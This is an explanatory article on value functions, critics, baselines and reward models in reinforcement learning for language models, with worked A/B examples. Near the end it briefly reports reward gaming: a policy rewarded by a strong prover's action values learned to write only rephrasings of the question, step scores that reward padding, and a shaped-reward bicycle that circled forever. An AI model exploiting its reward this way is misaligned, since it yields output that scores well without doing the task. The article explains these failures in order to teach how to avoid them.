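# Value-function learning for language model generation and post-training

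## What a value estimate is when a language model writes

A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. For a language model, a value function takes an unfinished text and predicts how good the text will be if the model finishes it. Developers use these predictions mainly in post-training, after a model has learned to imitate large amounts of text, when they adjust it so that its answers score well on some measure of quality. They can also use them later to steer the model while it writes.

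A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state, which here is the language model.

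*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out the standard formulation. The last token of a response receives the score of the whole response as its reward, and every other token receives a reward of zero. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments. A cap on length guarantees that every response ends.

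### Return, value and advantage

The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the response. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount the return, so that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers of language models normally leave out this discount, because they care about the completed response and have no reason to favour its early tokens. With a single reward at the end and no discount, the return is the same from every prefix of a given response.

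The value is different from one prefix to the next, because it is an expectation over all the ways the text could continue. Three definitions cover what follows:

- V(s), the value of prefix s, is the expected return when a stated policy writes the rest.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return after adding token a to prefix s and then following the policy.
- Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, measures how much better token a is than the policy's average choice at s.

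If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the value of a prefix is the probability that a continuation from it will succeed, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO*.

Take a prompt after which the model writes either token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. Responses that begin with A go on to succeed with probability 0.75, and responses that begin with B with probability 0.25. The value of the prompt is then

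V(prompt) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

and the advantages follow by subtraction.

| First token | Probability under the policy | Action value Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

The advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities: 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0. This holds at every prefix and for every policy, because V is defined as the average of Q under the policy.

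Values depend on the policy as well as on the text. Suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The value of the prompt rises to 0.65, the advantage of A falls to +0.10 and that of B falls to −0.40, although the checker still scores every finished response exactly as before. This dependence on the policy is the main practical difference between a reward model and a critic, the network that predicts values during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers hold the reward model fixed and keep retraining the critic because the values it must predict change with the policy. Confusing reward with value is common enough that Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists it first among practical pitfalls.

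A token also has no value of its own. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) illustrates this by splitting the value of a prefix into two branches, one in which the model writes the token under study and one in which it writes something else. In the example, the worth of A comes from comparing 0.75 with 0.25 after this prompt, and the same token could be a mistake after another prompt.

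### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training changes the model's parameters so that expected reward goes up. The policy gradient gives the direction of that change:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Adv(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected reward, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the token it wrote at step t, and E is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage makes better-than-average tokens more likely and worse-than-average tokens less likely.

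Nobody knows the true advantages, so a training program has to put something else in their place. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several weights that leave the average update the same, among them the plain reward of the whole response and the return minus a baseline. A baseline b(s) is a quantity that the program subtracts from the return before the update. It may depend on the prefix but not on the token that comes next, and the proof that it does no harm takes two lines:

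E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline's contribution averages to zero.

Subtracting V(prompt) does affect the noise in the updates. A training run uses a limited number of responses, and whether each one succeeds is partly luck. In the A/B example, a response can begin with the weaker token B and still succeed. If the program weights tokens by the plain 0/1 reward, it then makes B more likely, and it learns nothing from failures because a weight of zero produces no update. Subtracting V(prompt) = 0.55 gives a success a weight of +0.45 and a failure a weight of −0.55, so the program learns from both.

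The gain is easy to compute if a single adjustable number, the log-odds of A against B, controls the first token. The term ∇ log π is then +0.4 when the model writes A and −0.6 when it writes B. The update from one sampled response has the following mean and variance:

| Weight on the first token | Mean update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.12 | 0.094 |
| Reward minus 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
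| Exact advantage | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Reward minus 2 | 0.12 | 0.622 |

The value baseline halves the variance here. The exact advantage removes nearly all of the variance because it averages over everything that happens after the first token. A poor baseline such as 2 keeps the mean correct but makes the noise much worse, so an inaccurate value estimate reduces efficiency even where it introduces no error on average. Schulman and colleagues write that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The "almost" is needed because, with sampled rewards, the best constant baseline in this example is 0.45 rather than 0.55, though using it would only reduce the variance from 0.047 to 0.045.

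In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) state that a baseline may use information that the policy never sees, such as a reference solution, provided that this information is independent of the current token given the text before it. This condition rules out later tokens of the same response, as well as its reward. If a program used each response's own final reward as its baseline, every weight would be zero and the model would never learn.

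The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained. In practice they often come from a slightly older copy, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. Programs correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and with the full ratio the baseline still cancels. But many programs cap or clip the ratio for stability. Han and Hu show that the baseline then no longer cancels in general, so adding a constant to every reward can change the average update.

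### Two ways to learn a value

A critic has to learn its predictions from sampled responses, and there are two basic choices of training target.

One is the Monte Carlo target, which is the return that the response received. The critic reads the response and predicts a value at every prefix. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the final reward. Suppose that the model writes A and then fails. The Monte Carlo target for V(prompt) is then 0, although the true value is 0.55. Over many responses, 55 percent of the targets are 1 and the rest are 0, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.55. All prefixes of one response share a target, but the critic can still learn different values for them because each prefix has its own average over the responses that begin with it.

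The alternative is bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own later prediction as part of the target. The one-step target is the next reward plus the predicted value of the next prefix. In the same failed response, the next reward is 0 because the text has not ended. If the critic currently predicts 0.75 for the prefix that ends in A, the target for V(prompt) is 0.75. If the current estimate of V(prompt) is 0.50, this target raises it, while the Monte Carlo target from the same response lowers it.

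Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the contrast with a drive home. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10. The drive home from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. The Monte Carlo target for the prediction made at the exit is therefore 23 minutes, which is known only on arrival. The bootstrapped target adds the 10 minutes elapsed to the 10 still expected, so the driver can compute it, as 20 minutes, while still behind the truck.

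Bootstrapped targets are less noisy than Monte Carlo targets. If the critic's predictions after A and B are exact, the bootstrapped target for the prompt is either 0.75 or 0.25, with a variance of 0.06, while the Monte Carlo target is either 0 or 1, with a variance of about 0.25. Both average 0.55. But if the critic predicts 0.90 after A, the bootstrapped target averages 0.64, and more samples will not correct it until the prediction after A improves. In a text with one reward at the end, only the prediction before the last token has a target that contains an observed reward, so corrections must pass back through many predictions to reach the early ones.

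These errors matter more when the policy update also relies on the critic's later predictions. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because noise increases the number of samples needed, while bias can lead training to a poor solution however many samples it has. Their generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two approaches, using one parameter to set how much the update relies on the critic's later predictions.

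### What values are for

During training, values help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a delayed result. A response of several thousand tokens may fail because of one bad step, and the final reward alone doesn't identify that step. If V is known before and after each step, the change in V shows where the error occurred. Wang and colleagues describe a mathematical solution that moves from a correct statement about a = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. They estimated the values by sampling continuations, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across that step. A correct step in a counting argument raised it by 0.430.

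Decoding is the process of choosing tokens when the model is in use. Value estimates can guide these choices without changing the model's parameters. In the A/B example, ordinary sampling succeeds 55 percent of the time. A decoder that always chose the action with the higher estimated value would succeed 75 percent of the time, provided the estimates correctly ranked A above B.

Value estimates were used in both ways before they were applied to text. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Go program with a value network that predicted the winner from a board position. Its developers trained the network by regression on the outcomes of finished games, which is the Monte Carlo approach. To choose a move, a tree search averaged the network's predictions with the results of quick simulated games.

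At first, the network memorized game outcomes instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game, which changed the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Successive prefixes of a language model's response likewise differ by one token and share one outcome.

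Value estimates entered language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, the early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy, and the critic was typically a copy of the language model with an output layer that produced a single number. Many developers have since dropped the critic and instead compare several responses to the same prompt. This avoids the need for a second large model and often works better than using a poorly fitted critic, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

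## How text generation differs from the usual setting of action-value learning

Action-value methods learn Q(s, a) and choose actions by comparing the estimates. The best-known one is Q-learning, which became prominent in its neural-network form through Atari video games. Researchers still use these games as a test, for example in *Counteractive RL* (2026). An Atari program sees the screen, picks one of at most 18 joystick actions and collects points as it plays. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

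r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next screen, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum is the highest estimated action value on that screen. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one to explore, a rule called epsilon-greedy.

Text generation fits the same formal framework, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore be the whole prefix, because the most recent token alone carries too little information about what came before. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with a sentence that has reached the word "brown". With the full prefix as the state, the framework describes token generation exactly, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy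 Optimization* (2026). But in *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) list several properties that make this process unusual, including its deterministic transitions and huge set of actions. These properties affect which algorithms are suitable.

### Adding a token has a known result

In many reinforcement learning problems the same action can lead to different next states, so Q(s, a) is an average over them. Adding token a to prefix s always gives the same longer prefix, written s + a. The action value is therefore

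Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a)

The immediate reward r(s, a) is zero until the response ends. In the A/B example, Q(prompt, A) is the value of the prompt followed by A, which is 0.75.

Greydanus and Olah (2019) explain in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that a Q-function compares actions directly, while a state-value function V makes them hard to compare. This usual reason for learning Q is weaker in text generation, because a generator can compare tokens with V alone by appending each candidate and evaluating the result.

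The computation needed to choose a token with a state-value network depends on how many candidates the decoder considers. Chaudhari and colleagues give LLaMA's vocabulary size as 32,000 tokens, so scoring every token this way takes 32,000 evaluations at each position. Reusing the computation for the shared prefix reduces the work per evaluation but not the number of evaluations. A Q head, an output layer with one number per token, scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass. If the decoder considers only the ten most likely tokens, the state-value network needs only ten evaluations.

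During training, a transformer can predict the state value V at every prefix of a finished response in one pass, because the prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. One subtraction then gives the advantage of each token in the response. A Q head adds information only about tokens that the policy did not sample. Its estimates for those tokens have the least support from data, because each position in a sampled response supplies a direct target for only one of the head's 32,000 outputs.

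Deterministic transitions also give an exact rule for how far a token moves the value, which *TPPO* derives using Bayes' rule. Each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability among continuations that succeed to its probability among continuations that fail. In the A/B example, 82 percent of successful responses begin with A, against 33 percent of failures, a ratio of about 2.45. The odds at the prompt are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so the odds after A are 3 to 1, which is a success probability of 0.75. A token that is equally common in successes and failures leaves the value unchanged.

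### Prefixes form a tree

Every prefix has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Two responses can share a beginning, but once they differ they never reach the same state again. Most games lack this property. Go players, for example, can reach the same board position by playing the same moves in a different order.

The difference matters because bootstrapping gains much of its efficiency when different trajectories pass through the same state. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give the example of a shop that tests 100 web page designs that all lead to one checkout page. A Monte Carlo estimate of a design's value uses only the visitors who saw that design. A bootstrapped estimate multiplies the design's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it can estimate from visitors to all 100 designs. If the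 checkout state also records which design the visitor saw, there are 100 separate checkout states and this benefit disappears. In text generation, the state is the prefix, which always records the earlier tokens in this way.

Cheikhi and Russo make the comparison exact when a program stores a separate estimate for each state. As the amount of data grows, the mean squared error of bootstrapping divided by that of Monte Carlo approaches a number they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state s, this coefficient is a weighted average, over the states that follow s, of the share of trajectories reaching each one that came through s. In a tree every share is 1, so the errors are equal.

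In their simulations of a process with five states at each step and a horizon of 120 steps, bootstrapping reduced the error of a value estimate about fivefold, and the error of a difference between two values by up to a hundredfold. In another simulated process, trajectories from different starting points stayed apart for a set number of steps before meeting. Bootstrapping helped less the later they met, and when they met only at the end, the estimates with and without bootstrapping were identical.

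Monte Carlo and bootstrapping also give the same estimate in the A/B example. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled responses begin with A and 45 of those succeed, while 40 begin with B and 10 of those succeed. Monte Carlo estimates the value of the prompt as 55/100 = 0.55. Bootstrapping first estimates the values after A and B as 45/60 = 0.75 and 10/40 = 0.25, then combines them as 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. Bootstrapped targets are less noisy if accurate predictions after A and B already exist, but here those predictions come from the same 100 responses.

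Whether bootstrapping helps in text generation depends on how well the critic generalizes across prefixes. A neural network does not store a separate value for each prefix. Two solutions may reach the same equation in different words, and a critic that represents them similarly can use one to learn about the other. Greydanus and Olah describe this as merging nearby paths. They warn that networks tend to merge the wrong paths early in training, and that bootstrapping amplifies the resulting errors far more than Monte Carlo does.

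When several sampled responses share a prefix and then diverge, they form a tree, and their outcomes give a value for each branch. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) uses the differences between these values to give separate credit to the tokens where the responses diverge.

### Values along a response form a martingale

With one final reward and no discount, the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later:

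V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) V(s + a)

A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. In the A/B example, the first token moves the value from 0.55 to either 0.75 or 0.25, and the average of these under the policy is still 0.55. The rest of the response then moves the value to 1 or 0.

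Because each advantage is the change in value across one token, adding the advantages along a response cancels every intermediate value:

Σₜ Adv(sₜ, aₜ) = R − V(prompt)

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats R − V(prompt) as the total credit to distribute over the tokens. The table shows this total for each kind of response in the example.

| Response | Probability | First token's advantage | Sum of later advantages | Total |
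|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 0.45 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| A, fails | 0.15 | +0.20 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| B, succeeds | 0.10 | −0.30 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| B, fails | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.55 |

Token A still has an advantage of +0.20 even though the response fails, because the mistake came later. An algorithm that assigned the total to every token would penalize A as well as the mistake.

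The size of the advantages is also limited. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected squared advantages along a response add up to V(prompt) × (1 − V(prompt)), the variance of the final reward. In the example, the first token contributes 0.06 and the later tokens contribute 0.1875, for a total of 0.2475. With a reward of 0 or 1, the total cannot exceed 0.25, however long the response is. Zhao and colleagues allow responses of up to 20,480 tokens. If the variance were spread evenly over that many tokens, the typical advantage of a token would be about 0.0035.

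The spread is very uneven in practice. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, estimated values before and after each step of solutions to mathematics problems and found that most steps made little or no difference. This is partly because the policy often puts nearly all its probability on one token. Zhao and colleagues show that a position where the most likely token has probability 0.99 can contribute at most 0.01 to the variance. The choice of token also tends to matter more where the policy is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the chance of success differed between alternative next tokens in the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The squared difference was roughly level across most of a response but about six times higher at the 0.25 percent of positions where the model was most uncertain.

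A critic therefore has to be very accurate, because independent errors of 0.05 in its predictions at neighbouring prefixes would obscure most of the true advantages. The martingale property also implies that the critic's average prediction over many responses from the current policy should be the same early and late in the response. If that average drifts steadily up or down, the critic has a fault.

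Some training methods give rewards before the end of the text. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO for language models usually adds a reward term at every token to keep the policy near a reference model. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger teacher model to supply a reward at every token. With these earlier rewards, the value of the current prefix is no longer a martingale by itself, but the sum of that value and the reward collected so far is.

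### Generation can restart from any prefix

A program can return to an earlier point in a response just by feeding the prefix back into the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues contrast this with Gym, a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, which allows resets only to the initial state. Because it can restart from s, the program can estimate V(s) without a critic by sampling several continuations from s and averaging their rewards. The estimate is unbiased for the current policy, and VinePPO uses it in place of a value network.

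*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a method that returns to selected positions in a response, keeps the text up to that point and samples a new ending, so that several responses share one beginning. A program can then train on the new endings.

Sampling is too noisy to assign credit to individual tokens without an impractical number of continuations. With a success probability of 0.55, an average over 100 continuations has a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing it to 0.0035, the size of a typical advantage in the evenly spread response above, would take about 20,000 continuations from one prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues need fewer continuations because they estimate one advantage for each reasoning step and assign it to every token in the step.

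### A maximum over the vocabulary picks out errors

Q-learning takes a maximum over estimated action values, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Greydanus and Olah explain this with a casino visitor who plays a hundred slot machines, hits the jackpot on one, and concludes from that machine that the casino is a wonderful place to gamble.

Taking the maximum of noisy value estimates tends to overestimate the best action's value, and the error grows with the number of actions. Suppose every action has a true value of 0.5 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected maximum estimate is about 0.68 with 18 actions and about 0.91 with 32,000. In Q-learning, this overestimate becomes part of the target for the previous prefix, where another maximum can increase it again. Double Q-learning, a standard remedy,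 selects the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, which removes much of the bias when the two sets have independent errors.

Errors for unlikely tokens are harder to remove because they come from a lack of data. At most prefixes, a trained language model gives almost all its probability to a few tokens, so sampled responses rarely contain the others. The estimated values of those rare tokens are extrapolations, and two networks trained on the same responses may make the same mistake. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues encountered erroneous values for very unlikely tokens in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). Their method for dialogue takes the maximum over roughly the choices found in the data and lowers the values of other tokens.

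Averaging the value estimates under the policy, instead of taking their maximum, avoids most of the difficulty. Adding a third token to the A/B example, with probability 0.0001 and a mistaken value estimate of 0.95, raises the maximum from 0.75 to 0.95 but changes the policy's average by less than 0.0001. However, the average estimates the value of the current policy, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best possible policy, so an algorithm that uses the average needs a separate way to improve the policy.

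A pretrained language model already has a strong policy, which favours methods that adjust its probabilities directly. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe initialising the Q-function as a key barrier for action-value methods. They write that reinforcement learning on natural-language tasks would be completely infeasible without a pretrained policy to start from. A newly added Q head outputs random values, so choosing the token with the highest value produces nonsense. The model's own output scores also give one number per token, but they measure how likely each token is to come next and don't directly predict the reward the developer wants. Brown and colleagues address this by deriving the Q-function from the policy and a separate state value, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

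Exploration also works differently in text generation. An Atari-playing agent can occasionally take a random action and recover. In a response of 20,480 tokens, choosing uniformly from the vocabulary 1 percent of the time would insert about 205 random tokens. Sampling from the policy already produces varied text, nearly all of it plausible.

### The reward can be tens of thousands of steps away

One-step bootstrapping works best when rewards arrive often, because it passes a reward back only one prediction at a time. If a program stored a separate value for each prefix and updated all the values at once using the previous round's estimates, a reward at the end of the longest responses Zhao and colleagues allow would take 20,480 rounds to affect the prompt's value. Updating from the end backwards, or sharing what the critic learns across prefixes, makes this faster.

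Brown and colleagues consider the one-step targets common in Q-learning unsuitable for text generation. They use targets that combine predictions from many later positions, so that the final reward can affect the predictions at early tokens in one update. Discounting, another common tool for long tasks, does not help either, because a discount of 0.99 per token would shrink a reward 1,000 tokens away to 0.00004 of its size.

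One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Brown and colleagues show that this gives the same training objective when there is no discount, even with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. This removes the long chain of decisions, but it also removes the values of partial responses and makes every possible response a separate action.

Long tasks have limited Q-learning outside language as well. Q-learning is attractive because it can learn off-policy, from text or behaviour that another policy produced. In AIhub's *RL without TD learning* (2025), a researcher wrote that methods that learn from their own current samples, such as PPO, had reasonably good recipes for scaling up, but that no off-policy method had yet scaled well to complex tasks with long horizons. This is one researcher's judgment, but it fits the difficulties described here.

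### Where the simple picture fails

All of these properties assume that the model writes all the text after the prompt. In a dialogue or an agent's task, a user or tool writes some of it. The identity Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a) still holds within a message, but the action value of the token that ends the message is an average over the possible replies from the user or tool.

Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.50 before it asks a user a question. Half the time the reply is helpful and the chance rises to 0.90; otherwise it falls to 0.30. The average after the question is 0.60, so asking has an advantage of +0.10. The observed change is +0.40 or −0.20, and most of it reflects luck with the reply. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the general result for robots. The success probability is still a martingale, but an action's advantage is the expected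 change that follows it, which can differ from the observed change. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) likewise treats the true success probability of a language agent as a martingale over its interaction history.

One option is to treat a whole message as the action and learn its Q-value. *ArCHer* (2024) does this and also shows how to write the same task at the token level, with the environment's rewards arriving at the end of each message. If every message has L tokens and the discount per message is γ, the matching discount per token is γ^(1/L). For γ = 0.95 and messages of 100 tokens, that is about 0.9995.

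Restarting from an earlier point also becomes harder when the model interacts with people or tools. A program can feed an old transcript back into the model, but it cannot return a person to an earlier state of mind or take back an email that a tool has sent. Restarting therefore requires a simulated user, or a tool environment that can save and restore its state. Errors in a simulator carry over into the values estimated with it.

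Hidden information is another complication. A user may have a goal that the transcript doesn't mention, and a tool may depend on files that the agent has not read. Snell and colleagues therefore describe language tasks as partially observable, because the model has access to the history of tokens but not the full state of the world. They predict values from the whole history, which in effect averages over the hidden states consistent with it. One of their tests is the word game Wordle, where the target word is hidden and each reply narrows down the possibilities.

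Long tasks can also produce more text than a model can read at once, so some systems delete or summarize the oldest part. Different histories can then lead to the same visible text, so the critic's inputs no longer form a tree, and experience from those histories can again be combined. But the deleted text may still affect the outcome. In the web shop example, Cheikhi and Russo point out that bootstrapping gives biased estimates if the design a visitor saw affects the purchase rate at checkout and the state no longer includes that design. The same problem arises when an early instruction is missing from an agent's visible text, because two identical summaries may have quite different chances of success.

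## How reward models learn the score that values predict

A program can supply the final score when a problem has a known answer, but no simple program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good. For such tasks, developers train a reward model on people's choices.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. As *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers assume that a hidden score r lies behind these choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the scores into a probability:

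P(W preferred to L) = exp r(W) / (exp r(W) + exp r(L)) = σ(r(W) − r(L))

Here W is the response the person chose, L is the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(W) − r(L))

Suppose the network scores the chosen response at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which falls to about 0.05 when the gap reaches 3. When people disagree, the gap settles at a finite size. If 73 percent of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.

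Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the same choice as well as 1.5 and 0.5, because only the difference enters the formula. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. During reinforcement learning, subtracting the prompt's value as a baseline removes this arbitrary level.

A reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that produces one number at each token. The score is the number at the last token, because only that output depends on the whole response.

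### Reward models and critics

A reward model scores a finished text, and developers keep it fixed while they train the policy. They must keep retraining the critic as the policy changes, because the critic predicts that score from an unfinished text.

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen reward model needs only a forward pass over each response. A critic also needs training, which doubles the training computation and takes up a lot of memory.

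Predicting the score also requires information about the model that will finish the text. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) found that even GPT-5 predicted another model's chances of success poorly without enough information about that model. A finished proof can be graded without knowing who wrote it, but one model may be likely to complete a half-finished proof correctly where another would probably fail.

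A Bradley-Terry reward model has no training target in the middle of a response, so its output there has no defined meaning. Developers who initialize a critic from a reward model must still train the critic on returns.

Outcome reward models are closer to critics. They learn from solutions that a checker has marked correct or incorrect. According to Lambert, they produce a score at every token, and each score's training target is the label of the entire response, which is the Monte Carlo target from the first section. The score at the last token predicts the probability that the finished solution is correct, and earlier scores estimate the value of the prefix for the model that wrote the training solutions. These prefix estimates become outdated if developers freeze the outcome reward model and then train the policy.

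### Scoring the steps of a solution

A single score at the end does not identify which steps mattered, so a process reward model scores each step. Developers can obtain the labels to train it in several ways.

The most direct way to get labels for a reward model is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people mark steps in model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was valid but a poor suggestion. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learned to predict, after the last token of each step, the probability that the step was correct. Its training used labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. Multiplying the step probabilities gave a score for the whole solution.

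Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for a majority vote over the answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better than outcome labels in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with the large process model supplying the labels. The experiments tested only the selection of solutions, not reinforcement learning.

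Lambert notes that human step labels record whether a step is correct, and a step can be correct even when the solution is not on the right path. These labels are therefore different from values, since a true but useless step can get a positive label while the chance of success stays low.

Human labels are also expensive, so Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. Their program cut a solution off after a step, had a language model called the completer finish it eight times, and checked the answers. It could turn the results into two kinds of label:

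- The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the action value Q(s, a), with the step as the action and the completer as the policy, because its expected value is the completer's probability of success after the step. With eight completions and a true probability of 0.5, the label's standard error is about 0.18. Since action values depend on the policy, a different completer would give the same step a different expected label.

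The hard label estimates the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)⁸ if each attempt succeeds with probability q. For q = 0.25, this chance is 0.90, so a step will usually receive the label 1 even though the completer fails on three out of four attempts. More completions make such labels more common. With four completions, hard labels agreed with the researchers' own judgment on 86 percent of 160 steps, but agreement was lower with more completions.

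Using the step scores as rewards in PPO mostly worked well. The open model Mistral-7B rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on the harder MATH set. Training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8 percent on GSM8K and 31.3 percent on MATH.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the score should be the change in the chance of success across a step, because a high chance after the step may be due entirely to earlier ones. They measure this change for a separate model, which they call the prover, and write μ for it. Each step then has the weight

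Q^π(s, a) + α Adv^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training and α sets the strength of the progress score.

Using the policy as its own prover would only scale the average update by 1 + α, without changing its direction, because V(s) cancels as a baseline. A very strong prover is little better, because it can succeed from almost any prefix, so its advantages are close to zero. In the A/B example, a prover that made 32 attempts and kept any success would succeed 99.99 percent of the time even after the weaker token B. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's action values instead of its advantages, the policy learned to write only rephrasings of the question.

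A moderately capable prover worked best, and it could be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, the smaller model was the better prover for both. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7 percentage points higher than with an outcome reward model alone, and training needed about one-sixth as many samples to reach the accuracy that the outcome reward model gave.

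These scores can differ sharply. For example, a step may choose the right method but contain a sign error that the completer usually corrects. The completer might succeed in four of eight attempts that start before the step and in six of eight that start after it.

| Score | Result for this step | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | Negative | Correctness of the step |
| Soft completion label | 0.75 | Completer's success rate after the step |
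| Hard completion label | 1 | Whether any completion succeeded |
| Progress, with the completer as prover | +0.25 | Change in the success rate |

### How step scores change the goal

Adding a score for each step to the final reward can change which response gets the highest total. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, and a wrong one has eight steps of plausible padding that score 0.8 each. With a final reward of 1 for a correct answer, the correct solution totals 3.7 and the wrong one 6.4, so training favours the wrong one. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, removes the bonus for padding but creates an incentive to use fewer steps. Ten steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.82, so a policy could raise its score by merging the ten steps into one.

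In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in lecture slides on their paper. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Moving one place forward and one place back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can do better by circling forever than by arriving. In 1998, researchers training a simulated bicycle saw it ride in circles around its starting point for this reason.

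The remedy is to choose any function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential, and add only its changes:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each place closer to the goal. Moving forward adds 3 and moving back subtracts 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

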